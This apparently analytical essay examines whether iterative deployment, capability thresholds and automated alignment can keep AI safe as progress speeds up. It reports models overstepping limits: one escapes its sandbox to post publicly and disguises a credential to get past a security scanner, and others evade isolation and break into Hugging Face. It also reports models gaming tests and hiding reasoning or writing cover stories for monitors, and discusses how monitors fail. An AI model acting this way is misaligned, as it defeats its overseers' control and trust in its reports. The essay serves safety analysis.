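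In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), OpenAI wrote that it wanted to release less powerful AI first, to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. A gradual transition would give people and governments time to understand AI, regulate it and adapt the economy while the stakes were fairly low. But OpenAI also thought AI able to speed up its own development could bring major changes surprisingly quickly. It expected that even a transition that started slowly would probably be fast in its final stages, so labs would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments.

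OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published two years later, put more weight on continuity. The company had once pictured AGI as a sudden event, and in 2019 it initially withheld its language model GPT-2 out of caution. It now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. It concluded that the way to make the next system safe was to "learn from the current system", though it called lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

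Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to this history. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, he pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages, so the cautious approach was already iterative. Fortune (2025) reports that his larger worry was that the new account favoured releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

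The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about advanced AI, found OpenAI's account of AI's likely pace confusing. In *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, MIRI asks what "continuous" means. The question matters because continuous progress can still be fast. Learning from each system requires steps that are small and far enough apart in time, and OpenAI said little about the time between them.

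Later that year, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) did consider how fast AI might develop. OpenAI wrote that if AI develops like earlier technologies, society should have time to adapt and ordinary policy should work. It also wrote that if superintelligence arrives at an unprecedented pace, typical regulation probably won't be able to do much, and companies will need to work closely with several governments.

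### Google DeepMind's continuity assumption

Google DeepMind states its reliance on gradual progress more precisely in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). The paper assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities won't make large jumps while computing power, data and research effort grow gradually. If so, researchers can test their safety methods on each model and only have to prepare for abilities that could plausibly appear over the next few increases in scale.

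The assumption can hold however little calendar time each step takes. Suppose a lab studies its newest model each time its total inputs double. A doubling used to take a year, but AI researchers have cut that to five weeks. If each doubling still brings the same improvement, progress is as continuous as before, but the lab has five weeks to study each model instead of a year.

Shah and colleagues give four reasons for expecting continuity:

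1. Large jumps are rare in technologies that many people are working hard to improve. Researchers divide the work into many smaller problems, so a breakthrough on one of them usually has a limited effect on the whole. The AI Impacts study of historical jumps is part of their evidence.
2. Scores on broad sets of tasks tend to rise predictably with scale. In one study they cite, researchers predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power.
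3. Abilities at single tasks sometimes appear suddenly, but models almost never go from guessing to over 90% accuracy in one step. The two examples they describe each involved roughly ten times as much training compute, or more, and new models rarely make such a large leap in compute.
4. They find the specific arguments for a future jump weak. They take threshold effects most seriously, such as a level of coherent reasoning that unlocks many abilities at once.

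The second reason is less reassuring than it sounds, because another study they cite found errors of up to 20 percentage points in predictions of the effect of a tenfold increase in compute. With an error that large, a model predicted to fail at most tasks could succeed at most of them, or vice versa.

Many of these studies also varied the size of a model while keeping the tools and instructions around it fixed. Shah and colleagues accept that improvements in those tools might produce larger jumps. If people outside the lab found such an improvement, users of a released model could suddenly gain abilities that nobody had tested for safety. But release also helps a lab find out what its model can do, because its many users will probably discover abilities that the lab's staff missed.

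Shah and colleagues can accept surprises from AI if they are small, rare and limited to narrow skills. A critical commentary, *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans*, still calls the continuity assumption "scary as all hell".

Their plan allows for a takeoff driven by automated research. AI that does research adds to research effort, which is one of the inputs, so very rapid progress can be consistent with the assumption. But the lab would have very little calendar time to react, and Shah and colleagues say that AI would have to speed up safety work as well. Continuity makes the next model easier to foresee, but the lab still needs another way to prepare for it in time.

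### A model that wouldn't give up

In 2026 OpenAI tried the method on a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a geometry conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and OpenAI let some staff use it under monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed.

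In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat system, but the contest's instructions asked for submissions on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions and spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to keep it off the internet. Earlier models had given up at that point. In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, so the model disguised the credential.

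OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures, and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that tracks the whole task and can stop it, since a series of actions that each look harmless can add up to something nobody would have approved. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and what they missed was minor. The company then restored limited access.

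OpenAI gives no date for the pause. It announced the Erdős result about two months before publishing this account and restored access several weeks before publication, so the repair probably took weeks rather than many months.

The episode is good evidence that the method can work, because the failures appeared during limited use, did little harm and led to specific repairs. But although OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, other contestants had already seen the model's technique, and at least six later records built on it. This was harmless in a programming contest, but OpenAI would have been just as unable to take back something dangerous.

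### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026. On the same day, its investigators linked unusual activity on its systems to a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that OpenAI had been testing several models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them, communicated through unauthorised channels, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's, largely to cheat on the test by finding its answers.

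The models obtained limited private data from Hugging Face, but the incident didn't affect OpenAI's customer data or products. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot". The warning took a long time to reach the people who could act on it:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security investigation after an outage, makes repairs and later resumes testing |
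| 8 July | Agents have found new ways to communicate and reach the internet |
| 11 July | Agents gain access to Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its models' involvement |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full technical report |

Seven or eight weeks passed between the first observation and the response that stopped the tests. The leaders handling the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand what communication between the agents implied, so they repaired the damaged system without addressing the behaviour.

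OpenAI also already had some of the protection it needed, but it had protected its public products better than its internal research. It had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. The version of the monitors in use by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. In a later experiment, the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT could make a model more than a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same kind of test.

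OpenAI made substantial changes within about five weeks of disclosing its part. It now requires reasoning monitors for all training and testing in which models of similar or greater ability use tools. Staff must pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company also paused one kind of training for its newest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

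Gradualists can fairly cite this incident, since a serious failure came before a catastrophe and led a lab to change its practice. The delay is more worrying. In seven or eight weeks, the field would make more than three months' worth of progress at twice the old pace, and about a year and a half's worth at ten times the old pace. The 30-minute rule should make the response much faster, but only after a monitor has detected a problem.

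### Models that stay inside the lab

The models behind both episodes were for internal use, which is increasingly common. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Acharya and Delaney, 2025) described how companies were keeping systems considerably more capable than any public model in-house for months.

METR's assessment of Anthropic includes a chart comparing the company's public and internal models. Brinton uses this chart in *If it's not safe for the public* to calculate that the best internal model led the best public one by an average of about 5 points between late February and late September 2026, on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each point on Epoch's own index makes AI research about 9% more productive. If the two scales are similar, a 5-point lead would make researchers roughly 50% more productive.

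*Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's programming assistant Codex, on the period when only OpenAI had its Astra model. He called Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage" and said it had let his team move some plans forward by six months.

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the public to fall further behind the labs' internal models. If progress became ten times faster, a three-month release delay would leave the public behind by what used to be two and a half years of progress. Patel thinks the delay will also lengthen, because preparing a release slows down a lab that is racing to build the next model. The lab has to build safeguards against misuse, do legal work and teach the model skills that AI research doesn't need, such as designing slides.

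Several generations could then pass between releases. Suppose a lab's first training run takes three months and each later run takes half as long as the one before. The next four runs would together take less than three months, so if the lab needs three months to collect and apply the lessons from the first model, it will have trained four successors without them.

Safety concerns can widen the gap too. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. Some propose keeping these models for internal use, while others want to stop training new ones.

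Keeping a model inside the lab prevents outsiders from misusing it. But Patel argues that if a lab's monitors can't stop a user from making a biological weapon, the lab can't trust them to notice a model sabotaging its successor. An Anthropic spokesperson similarly told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Labs can also take a middle course and offer a model only to selected organisations. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* lists several models that companies offered this way in early 2026, including Anthropic's Mythos. Selected users can still report problems, and a lab can learn from its own staff, as OpenAI did with its long-running model. However, fewer people look for faults, and the wider public gets none of the time to adapt that OpenAI promised in 2023.

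### Failures that testing doesn't show

The AI researcher John Wentworth makes a more basic objection in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). He argues that if trial and error is enough to make AI safe, humanity will probably survive anyway, so people who want to prevent a catastrophe should concentrate on the cases where trial and error fails. A fast takeoff is one such case, because the first system to go through it has to be right. AI that behaves well in order to deceive its developers is another.

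Wentworth is at least as concerned about ordinary problems that go unnoticed. He imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. They fix some errors, but they also stop the program from reporting others. He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly, has the same effect. It corrects the faults that reviewers notice and rewards the model for faults they overlook. Each round of fixes can make the remaining problems harder to find.

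Developers may also not know what to look for. In another of his examples, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for the home. The generator works perfectly and the plans spread around the world. But nobody has asked whether it could easily be turned into a bomb, and testing it as a generator would not have led anyone to ask.

Some harms also take a long time to appear. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but a laboratory test couldn't reveal how decades of widespread use would affect people. A takeoff lasting a few months would leave no time to discover such a harm before much stronger AI arrived.

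Wentworth's division between worlds where iteration works and worlds where it fails is too sharp. Researchers can sometimes make a hidden problem visible, for example by training a small model to deceive and checking whether their tests catch it. A later essay, *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, considers whether careful iteration could turn a fairly well-controlled AI into one that fully accepts correction. However, it calls any attempt to build a superintelligence of that kind reckless and likely to fail.

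The Hugging Face incident doesn't fit the division either. People at OpenAI saw the warning signs in May, and the company could have fixed the problem, but the break-in still happened. So labs also need to get better at acting on the failures they can see.

The incident was unusually easy to investigate because the agents had openly discussed their plans in their written reasoning. Mills's sources say the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If a future model did that while breaking into another company's systems, the reasoning monitors OpenAI now requires could miss the break-in.

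## Capability thresholds and the time they leave to act

OpenAI took seven or eight weeks to act on the signs that preceded the Hugging Face break-in. In a frontier safety policy, an AI company tries to avoid such delays by deciding in advance what it will do. The company lists dangerous abilities, sets a capability threshold for each, and describes the safeguards it will add when a model reaches that threshold. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all include thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research.

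Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, sets an "alert threshold" some way below each dangerous level, so that a model should trigger the alert before it becomes dangerous. Google tests each new frontier model before its first release. If a model triggers an alert, staff assess how close it is to the dangerous level and draw up a response plan. If it has already reached that level, they must write a safety case before releasing it, which is a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

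Google uses the term "safety buffer" for the gap between the capability level that triggers an alert and the level that is dangerous. The gap has to be large enough to cover all the progress that could happen before the next round of tests.

### Warning time and response time

A safety buffer is a gap in ability, but people need calendar time to respond. The procedure therefore works only if warning time is longer than response time. Warning time runs from the first clear sign of a dangerous ability until that ability arrives. Response time is how long the lab needs to detect the sign, decide what to do and put a safeguard in place.

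Suppose a lab sets its alert six months of progress below the dangerous level, measured at the old pace, and needs six weeks to test a model and act on the result:

| Pace of progress, compared with the old pace | Warning time | Time left after a six-week response |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 26 weeks | 20 weeks |
| 2 times | 13 weeks | 7 weeks |
| 4.3 times | 6 weeks | none |
| 10 times | 18 days | safeguards come 24 days late |

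The margin is no longer enough once progress is about 4.3 times as fast as before. With OpenAI's seven or eight weeks instead of six, it would stop being enough at 3.3 to 3.7 times the earlier pace.

The table also assumes that the lab notices the sign immediately. If the lab tests every three months, a model could pass the alert level the day after a test, and the lab would find out 13 weeks later. The response would then take up to 19 weeks, and the margin could be too small even at 1.4 times the old pace. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is already about twice the old pace.

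One remedy is to test after a fixed amount of progress instead of a fixed number of weeks. In 2024, Google aimed to test its models each time their effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grew sixfold, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. But Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six in October 2024 because frequent testing left its teams too little time to test thoroughly and improve their methods, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

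A lab could also widen the margin. If progress became ten times faster, keeping six weeks of warning would require a margin of about 14 months of progress at the old pace. The lab would then be adding expensive safeguards to models that were still far from dangerous, and it would have to know fairly precisely where the danger began. Anthropic used to aim for a sixfold buffer in effective compute but dropped that figure in the same 2024 revision, explaining that the science of testing wasn't mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be.

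Model capabilities have become harder to measure since then. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it relied partly on background information and on limited evidence from Anthropic. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude from METR's later tests of public models that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. When a lab runs out of hard enough tests, writing new ones adds to the time it needs to respond.

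### Three definitions of self-improvement

The three companies define the danger differently:

| Threshold | What counts as reaching it | Speed implied | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated R&D | AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or progress doubles and AI is plausibly a substantial cause | 2 times | Pursue listed goals for security, monitoring and alignment, and publish risk reports with outside review |
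| OpenAI, High | AI helps every researcher as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | No figure | Add sufficient safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | 5 times | Add sufficient safeguards during development, and pause until it has them |
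| Google, acceleration | AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past | No figure | Strong protection against theft of the model, and a safety case before release or risky internal use |
| Google, automation | AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | No figure | The same, with still stronger protection against theft |

Anthropic defines a doubled pace as two years of ordinary progress in one. If computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold a year, their combined gain is ninefold a year, and a doubled pace would raise that to about 81-fold. Making researchers twice as productive wouldn't count as doubling the pace. The new pace must also be double the fastest pace Anthropic sustained over at least three model generations before AI contributed much to its research.

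OpenAI's Critical level dates from the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. The Metaculus forecasting question *When will an OpenAI model achieve a High risk level* gives the full wording. OpenAI's example is an improvement as large as the one from its o1 model to o3, "sped up to just 4 weeks". A May 2026 critique, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, still quotes that definition as current.

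According to the critique, the speed test is too permissive, and nobody can measure it because OpenAI doesn't define a generation or "several months". The arithmetic supports the first objection. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would make about 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace, or roughly three generations, before the test was met. The six-month margin also fails before the speed-up reaches fivefold. OpenAI could act sooner under the other half of its definition, a superhuman research scientist, but such a system would mean that takeoff had already begun.

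The critique proposes that OpenAI stop when an independent body finds that AI can complete tasks that take people two months with a 50% success rate. This threshold would be clearer, but it relies on METR's measure of task length, and METR is finding the best models harder to measure.

Google doesn't specify a speed for either of its levels. It can judge whether they have been reached partly by how much AI is speeding up its own research, since it doesn't expect outsiders to put much more effort into AI research than it does. It requires a safety case before releasing a model or using it internally in high-risk ways, but not before developing it further. In October, according to FutureSearch, the model card for Gemini 4 Argon listed both levels as "not reached".

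Under any threshold defined by speed, a lab's warning time for every other danger has already halved by the time it measures a doubled pace. Anthropic's definition partly avoids this problem because it covers a doubling that the company observes *or expects*.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Such a pledge largely removes the problem of response time inside the lab, because the lab can pause for as long as it needs to prepare its safeguards. Without the pledge, the lab has to finish the safeguards before the next model is ready.

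Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and dropped the commitment. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member wrote that the company preferred flexible responses to binding itself in advance.

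In its current policy, Anthropic argues that the risk to society depends on what all AI developers do. If careful companies pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones determine how fast AI advances, and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

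Anthropic therefore split its policy into promises it will keep whatever its competitors do and recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists the promises, which include keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. For automated research, Anthropic promises to pursue goals it sets itself in a public Frontier Safety Roadmap. The strictest measures, including security good enough to stop most state-backed thieves, are now recommendations.

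SaferAI, which grades companies' safety policies, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0*, a summary of the change. The new score put the policy in SaferAI's "weak" category. Anthropic can also abandon the Roadmap goals more easily than the old pledge, because it describes them as public goals and "not hard commitments".

Anthropic's reasoning is fairly persuasive about rivals, because a company that stops alone in a close race gains the world little time. The reasoning is less persuasive about accidents inside Anthropic, such as a model sabotaging the training of its successor, because a pause would remove that risk whatever other companies did. Anthropic also dropped the pledge less than nine months before it said it had reached the threshold for automated research, the point at which outsiders would most have wanted to rely on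 the pledge.

Anthropic still makes two conditional promises to delay a model that crosses the threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will hold its own back until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. It will also hold back if every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case and Anthropic's own precautions are weaker. Neither promise covers a close race against careless competitors, which may be the most dangerous way for a fast takeoff to happen. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, and that it will often lack the information to know which case it is in.

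A pledge to pause at a capability threshold depends on someone deciding that the threshold has been reached. In July, several AI safety experts told Fortune that the Hugging Face hack appeared to show OpenAI's models reaching the Critical level of risk. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) notes that OpenAI had promised to pause development at that level until it found better controls. OpenAI did pause some training after the hack, but it had rated the hacking abilities of its models up to GPT-5.6 Sol as High, not Critical. For a newer model, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" Critical hacking abilities, and it disclosed this the day after reaching that conclusion. So a lab can disclose a warning quickly, even if building the safeguards takes much longer.

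### One threshold through 2026

Anthropic argued in its February risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, but found the report's evidence inadequate and said it would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. More importantly, it had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it fully.

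METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after Opus 4.6 was released, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report of the model automating a key field. Such evidence takes months to accumulate, and in a fast takeoff much stronger models would arrive before it was available.

Anthropic kept revising the threshold it uses to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement. In February, the threshold was compressing two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic said some readers had pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of AI progress or researchers' productivity, and in April it specified the former. In July it excluded cases where AI contributes a great deal but something else slows progress, leaving the overall pace unchanged. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

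Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, described the company's models as of 15 July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. The *Risk Report* also listed as a limitation that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale.

The estimates then rose quickly. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in late September, weeks before METR published its higher estimate. METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company had crossed it.

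Anthropic's position changed within days. It had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it said in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model hadn't met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it announced in an amended filing that the company had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of Anthropic's research.

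Anthropic declared the threshold met before the evidence from current models was conclusive, which is how an early warning should work. But if METR is right about July, the declaration came almost four months late. At twice the old pace, Anthropic would have made nearly eight months' worth of progress in that time, more than the whole margin in the example above.

### What the declaration changed

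The declaration didn't oblige Anthropic to stop training or slow down. Anthropic's policy doesn't set a waiting period either, meaning a fixed delay before the company may use a new model to improve later ones. What the policy does require at this threshold is mostly work that was already under way:

- **Attacking its own safeguards.** Anthropic must get better at finding ways around its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it reached this goal on 6 October, about three months early and a month before the declaration.
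- **Security.** The company must carry out ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the best-equipped attackers. Anthropic doubts that one idea, isolated networks, will be feasible within the next one to two years, and it says powerful AI may arrive in that time.
- **Monitoring.** It must keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models.
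- **Alignment.** It must test its models' behaviour systematically, including by examining their internal workings.
- **Outside review.** It must publish its progress on all of this, and at least one independent expert must review it.

The security item is the clearest case of a response taking longer than the warning allows, because Anthropic expects that the safeguard may not be ready before the AI it is meant to protect.

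The policy requires a full external review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. Anthropic says it based its declaration on future models and that Mythos 5.2 hasn't crossed the threshold, so the requirement may not apply to any model it has released so far. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the trust that helps oversee the company could have requested an outside review of the August report but hadn't. METR reviewed the section on automated research.

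The policy's deadlines stay the same however fast AI improves:

| Step in Anthropic's policy | Time allowed | Progress in that time at 2 times the old pace | At 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the next risk report | 3 to 6 months | 6 to 12 months | 2½ to 5 years |
| Publish an analysis after finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks | 30 days | 2 months | 10 months |
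| Outside reviewers comment on a risk report | 30 days | 2 months | 10 months |

A risk report can also be up to 30 days out of date when Anthropic publishes it. The company introduced this allowance in July so that its reports could be more thorough. These deadlines apply only to publishing, and the company can act on a danger before then. But outsiders would learn of the danger late. If AI progress were ten times faster, an outside reviewer could spend the full 30 days on a model and finish when it was behind by what used to be ten months of progress.

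Shortening the deadlines would be difficult, because crossing this threshold makes the reviewers' job harder. Anthropic warns in its recommendations for the industry that AI systems might by then do much of the research behind a risk assessment and be able to manipulate the evidence. Reviewers would have to consider whether the models had tampered with the results, which takes more time than checking a report that people wrote.

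## Using each generation of AI to make the next one safe

If people can't check new models as fast as AI can build them, a lab can have AI do much of the checking. The leading labs plan to use AI for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Each model would help make the next one safe, so safety work would speed up along with AI development.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes such a plan as a chain. People first satisfy themselves that model 1 isn't secretly pursuing goals of its own. Copies of model 1 then work with human researchers to run experiments on model 2, look for ways to make it misbehave, and combine the results into an estimate of how likely it is to be safe. If the estimate is high enough, the lab puts model 2 to work and it helps examine model 3, with people doing less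 of the research at each step.

The chain holds only under two conditions:

- Each model has to be only slightly more capable than the one that checks it, so that the checker can still judge it.
- Safety research has to speed up at least as much as capability research. Otherwise the lab will finish the next model before it knows how to make it safe.

The steps between generations have to be small, but they can be quick. This approach could therefore work, in principle, even in a takeoff of a few months, which would be too short for iterative deployment at the speed of human researchers.

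### How much the labs depend on it

In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist, Altman and Pachocki (2026), wrote that they expect to need AIs "to iterate alongside us" for alignment research to advance far enough. The automated researcher OpenAI wants for this purpose would also speed up capability research, so the company would have to start accelerating AI development to get help with alignment. In September, Fortune reported that OpenAI had admitted it doesn't yet know how to get safely to "aligned, full RSI".

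Anthropic wrote in August that automating alignment research is becoming more important "to let safety research keep pace" as AI begins to build itself. Google DeepMind's safety plan likewise says that if AI greatly speeds up research, AI will have to speed up safety work too. Anthropic also said, in a June post quoted by Scientific American, that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development so that alignment research can keep up.

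### Experiments so far

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave Claude agents a miniature version of the chain's central problem of how a weaker supervisor can train a stronger model. The supervisor was a small language model that made many mistakes, and the student was a model eight times its size. The student had to learn which of two chat answers people would prefer. A score of 0 meant the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from the correct answers.

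Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents, which had the researchers' code to build on, then reached 0.97 in five days. This took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000. The agents could submit answers for scoring an unlimited number of times, so 0.97 is probably somewhat inflated.

The agents' methods didn't always work elsewhere. The best one also worked on mathematics and programming problems, but another failed on programming. When the researchers tried one of the better methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they applied it badly.

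The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. For example, an agent could change one answer, resubmit the whole set, and learn from the new score whether the change was right. The researchers patched some of these loopholes, but the agents found others.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could reduce ten known faults in AI models, including deception, agreement with users' mistaken beliefs, and obedience to instructions hidden in a document. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small model for about half an hour on one chip, looked at the score and tried again. Another AI read the code and blocked any method that used test data or copied a stronger model's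 behaviour. The best methods reduced all ten faults on tests the agents had never seen, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

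In most of these tests, a strong AI corrected much weaker ones, which is the reverse of what the chain requires. Chen and colleagues also ran one early trial in which a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scored two points higher than Sonnet on the Epoch Capabilities Index. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit. The released version, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

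That is good evidence for a single link, but the link was an easy one. Two points is well under the usual gap between Anthropic's best internal and public models, and the early version of Opus had already received some alignment training. Sonnet also used the same audit to improve its data, which probably inflated the final score, and the audit covered only known faults.

### Why a fast takeoff might help

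A fast takeoff would also supply a lot of labour for safety research. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) argues that running alignment experiments takes largely the same skills as running capability experiments, so AI should learn to do both at around the same time. Wen and colleagues' agents cost about $22 an hour, including computing, so a million dollars buys about 45,000 hours, roughly what 22 people work in a year. An agent's hour may be worth less than a good researcher's, but a lab could buy far more hours from agents than it could get by hiring researchers.

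Much safety work is also ordinary engineering. Cotton-Barratt's examples include checking training data for anything that might teach a model bad habits, and supervising a model while it trains. A lab can do more of this work by assigning more AI to it, without waiting for a new theory. With more engineering labour, OpenAI might well have had its existing monitors running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

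People may also be able to check research that AI does faster than they could. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them. They expect such checking to get harder if labs reward agents only for results.

Cotton-Barratt sees experiments and engineering mainly as a way to keep AI safe enough to avoid a catastrophe until AI can also do the conceptual work, such as deciding what "aligned" should mean and how to measure it. He doesn't expect experiments and engineering to solve the whole problem.

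### Why safety research may fall behind

That conceptual work is harder to automate because there is no clear signal of progress. A capability researcher can train a model and test whether it improved. An alignment researcher wants to know how a model would behave if it had the chance to do serious harm, but nobody can safely give it that chance. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and simulated scenarios, and then judge how well the results predict the model's real behavior.

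Experiments on the most serious faults may also be slow. Chen and colleagues' agents could try hundreds of ideas because each training run took half an hour, but some faults may appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days. Chen and colleagues expect alignment to keep improving, though perhaps more slowly than capability.

Amdahl's law shows how a modest difference in automation can become a large difference in speed. Suppose AI does its share of any research 30 times as fast as people would. If it can do 93% of capability research, that research becomes about 10 times as fast. If it can do only 70% of safety research, because people still have to interpret the results, safety research becomes about 3 times as fast.

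Now suppose that each new model represents six months of capability progress at the old pace and needs six months of safety research at the old pace. The lab finishes a model every 18 days, mostly by training existing models further, but needs two months to make each one safe:

| Months since the speed-up began | Models built | Models made safe | Models waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
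| 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| 12 | 20 | 6 | 14 |

Safety research is three times as fast as it used to be, but after six months the last model the lab has made safe is model 3 and the newest is model 10. Those seven generations would have taken three and a half years at the old pace, so the step between the two models is no longer small. The lab must either have model 3 judge model 10 or give the safety work to models that nobody has properly checked.

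A head start wouldn't help for long. A lab that had already done the safety work for two future models would use up its lead in less than two months. If it instead waited for the safety work each time, capabilities would advance at three times the old pace, and what used to be five years of progress would take 20 months instead of six months.

The example also assumes that every model needs the same amount of safety work. Bowkis and colleagues expect the work to become harder, because more capable AI has more ways to misbehave and produces research that is harder for people to evaluate.

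### How errors pass down the chain

If a lab wrongly concludes that model 2 is safe, an unsafe model then helps to judge model 3. If each judgement has a 95% chance of being right and nobody catches the mistakes, the chance that ten judgements are all right is about 60%.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't rely on later experiments to correct earlier errors, as most sciences do, because an overconfident safety assessment could lead a lab to deploy a dangerous AI before anyone finds the mistake. They also expect AI errors to be harder to spot than human ones, partly because, as Wentworth warned, training AI on human approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers miss.

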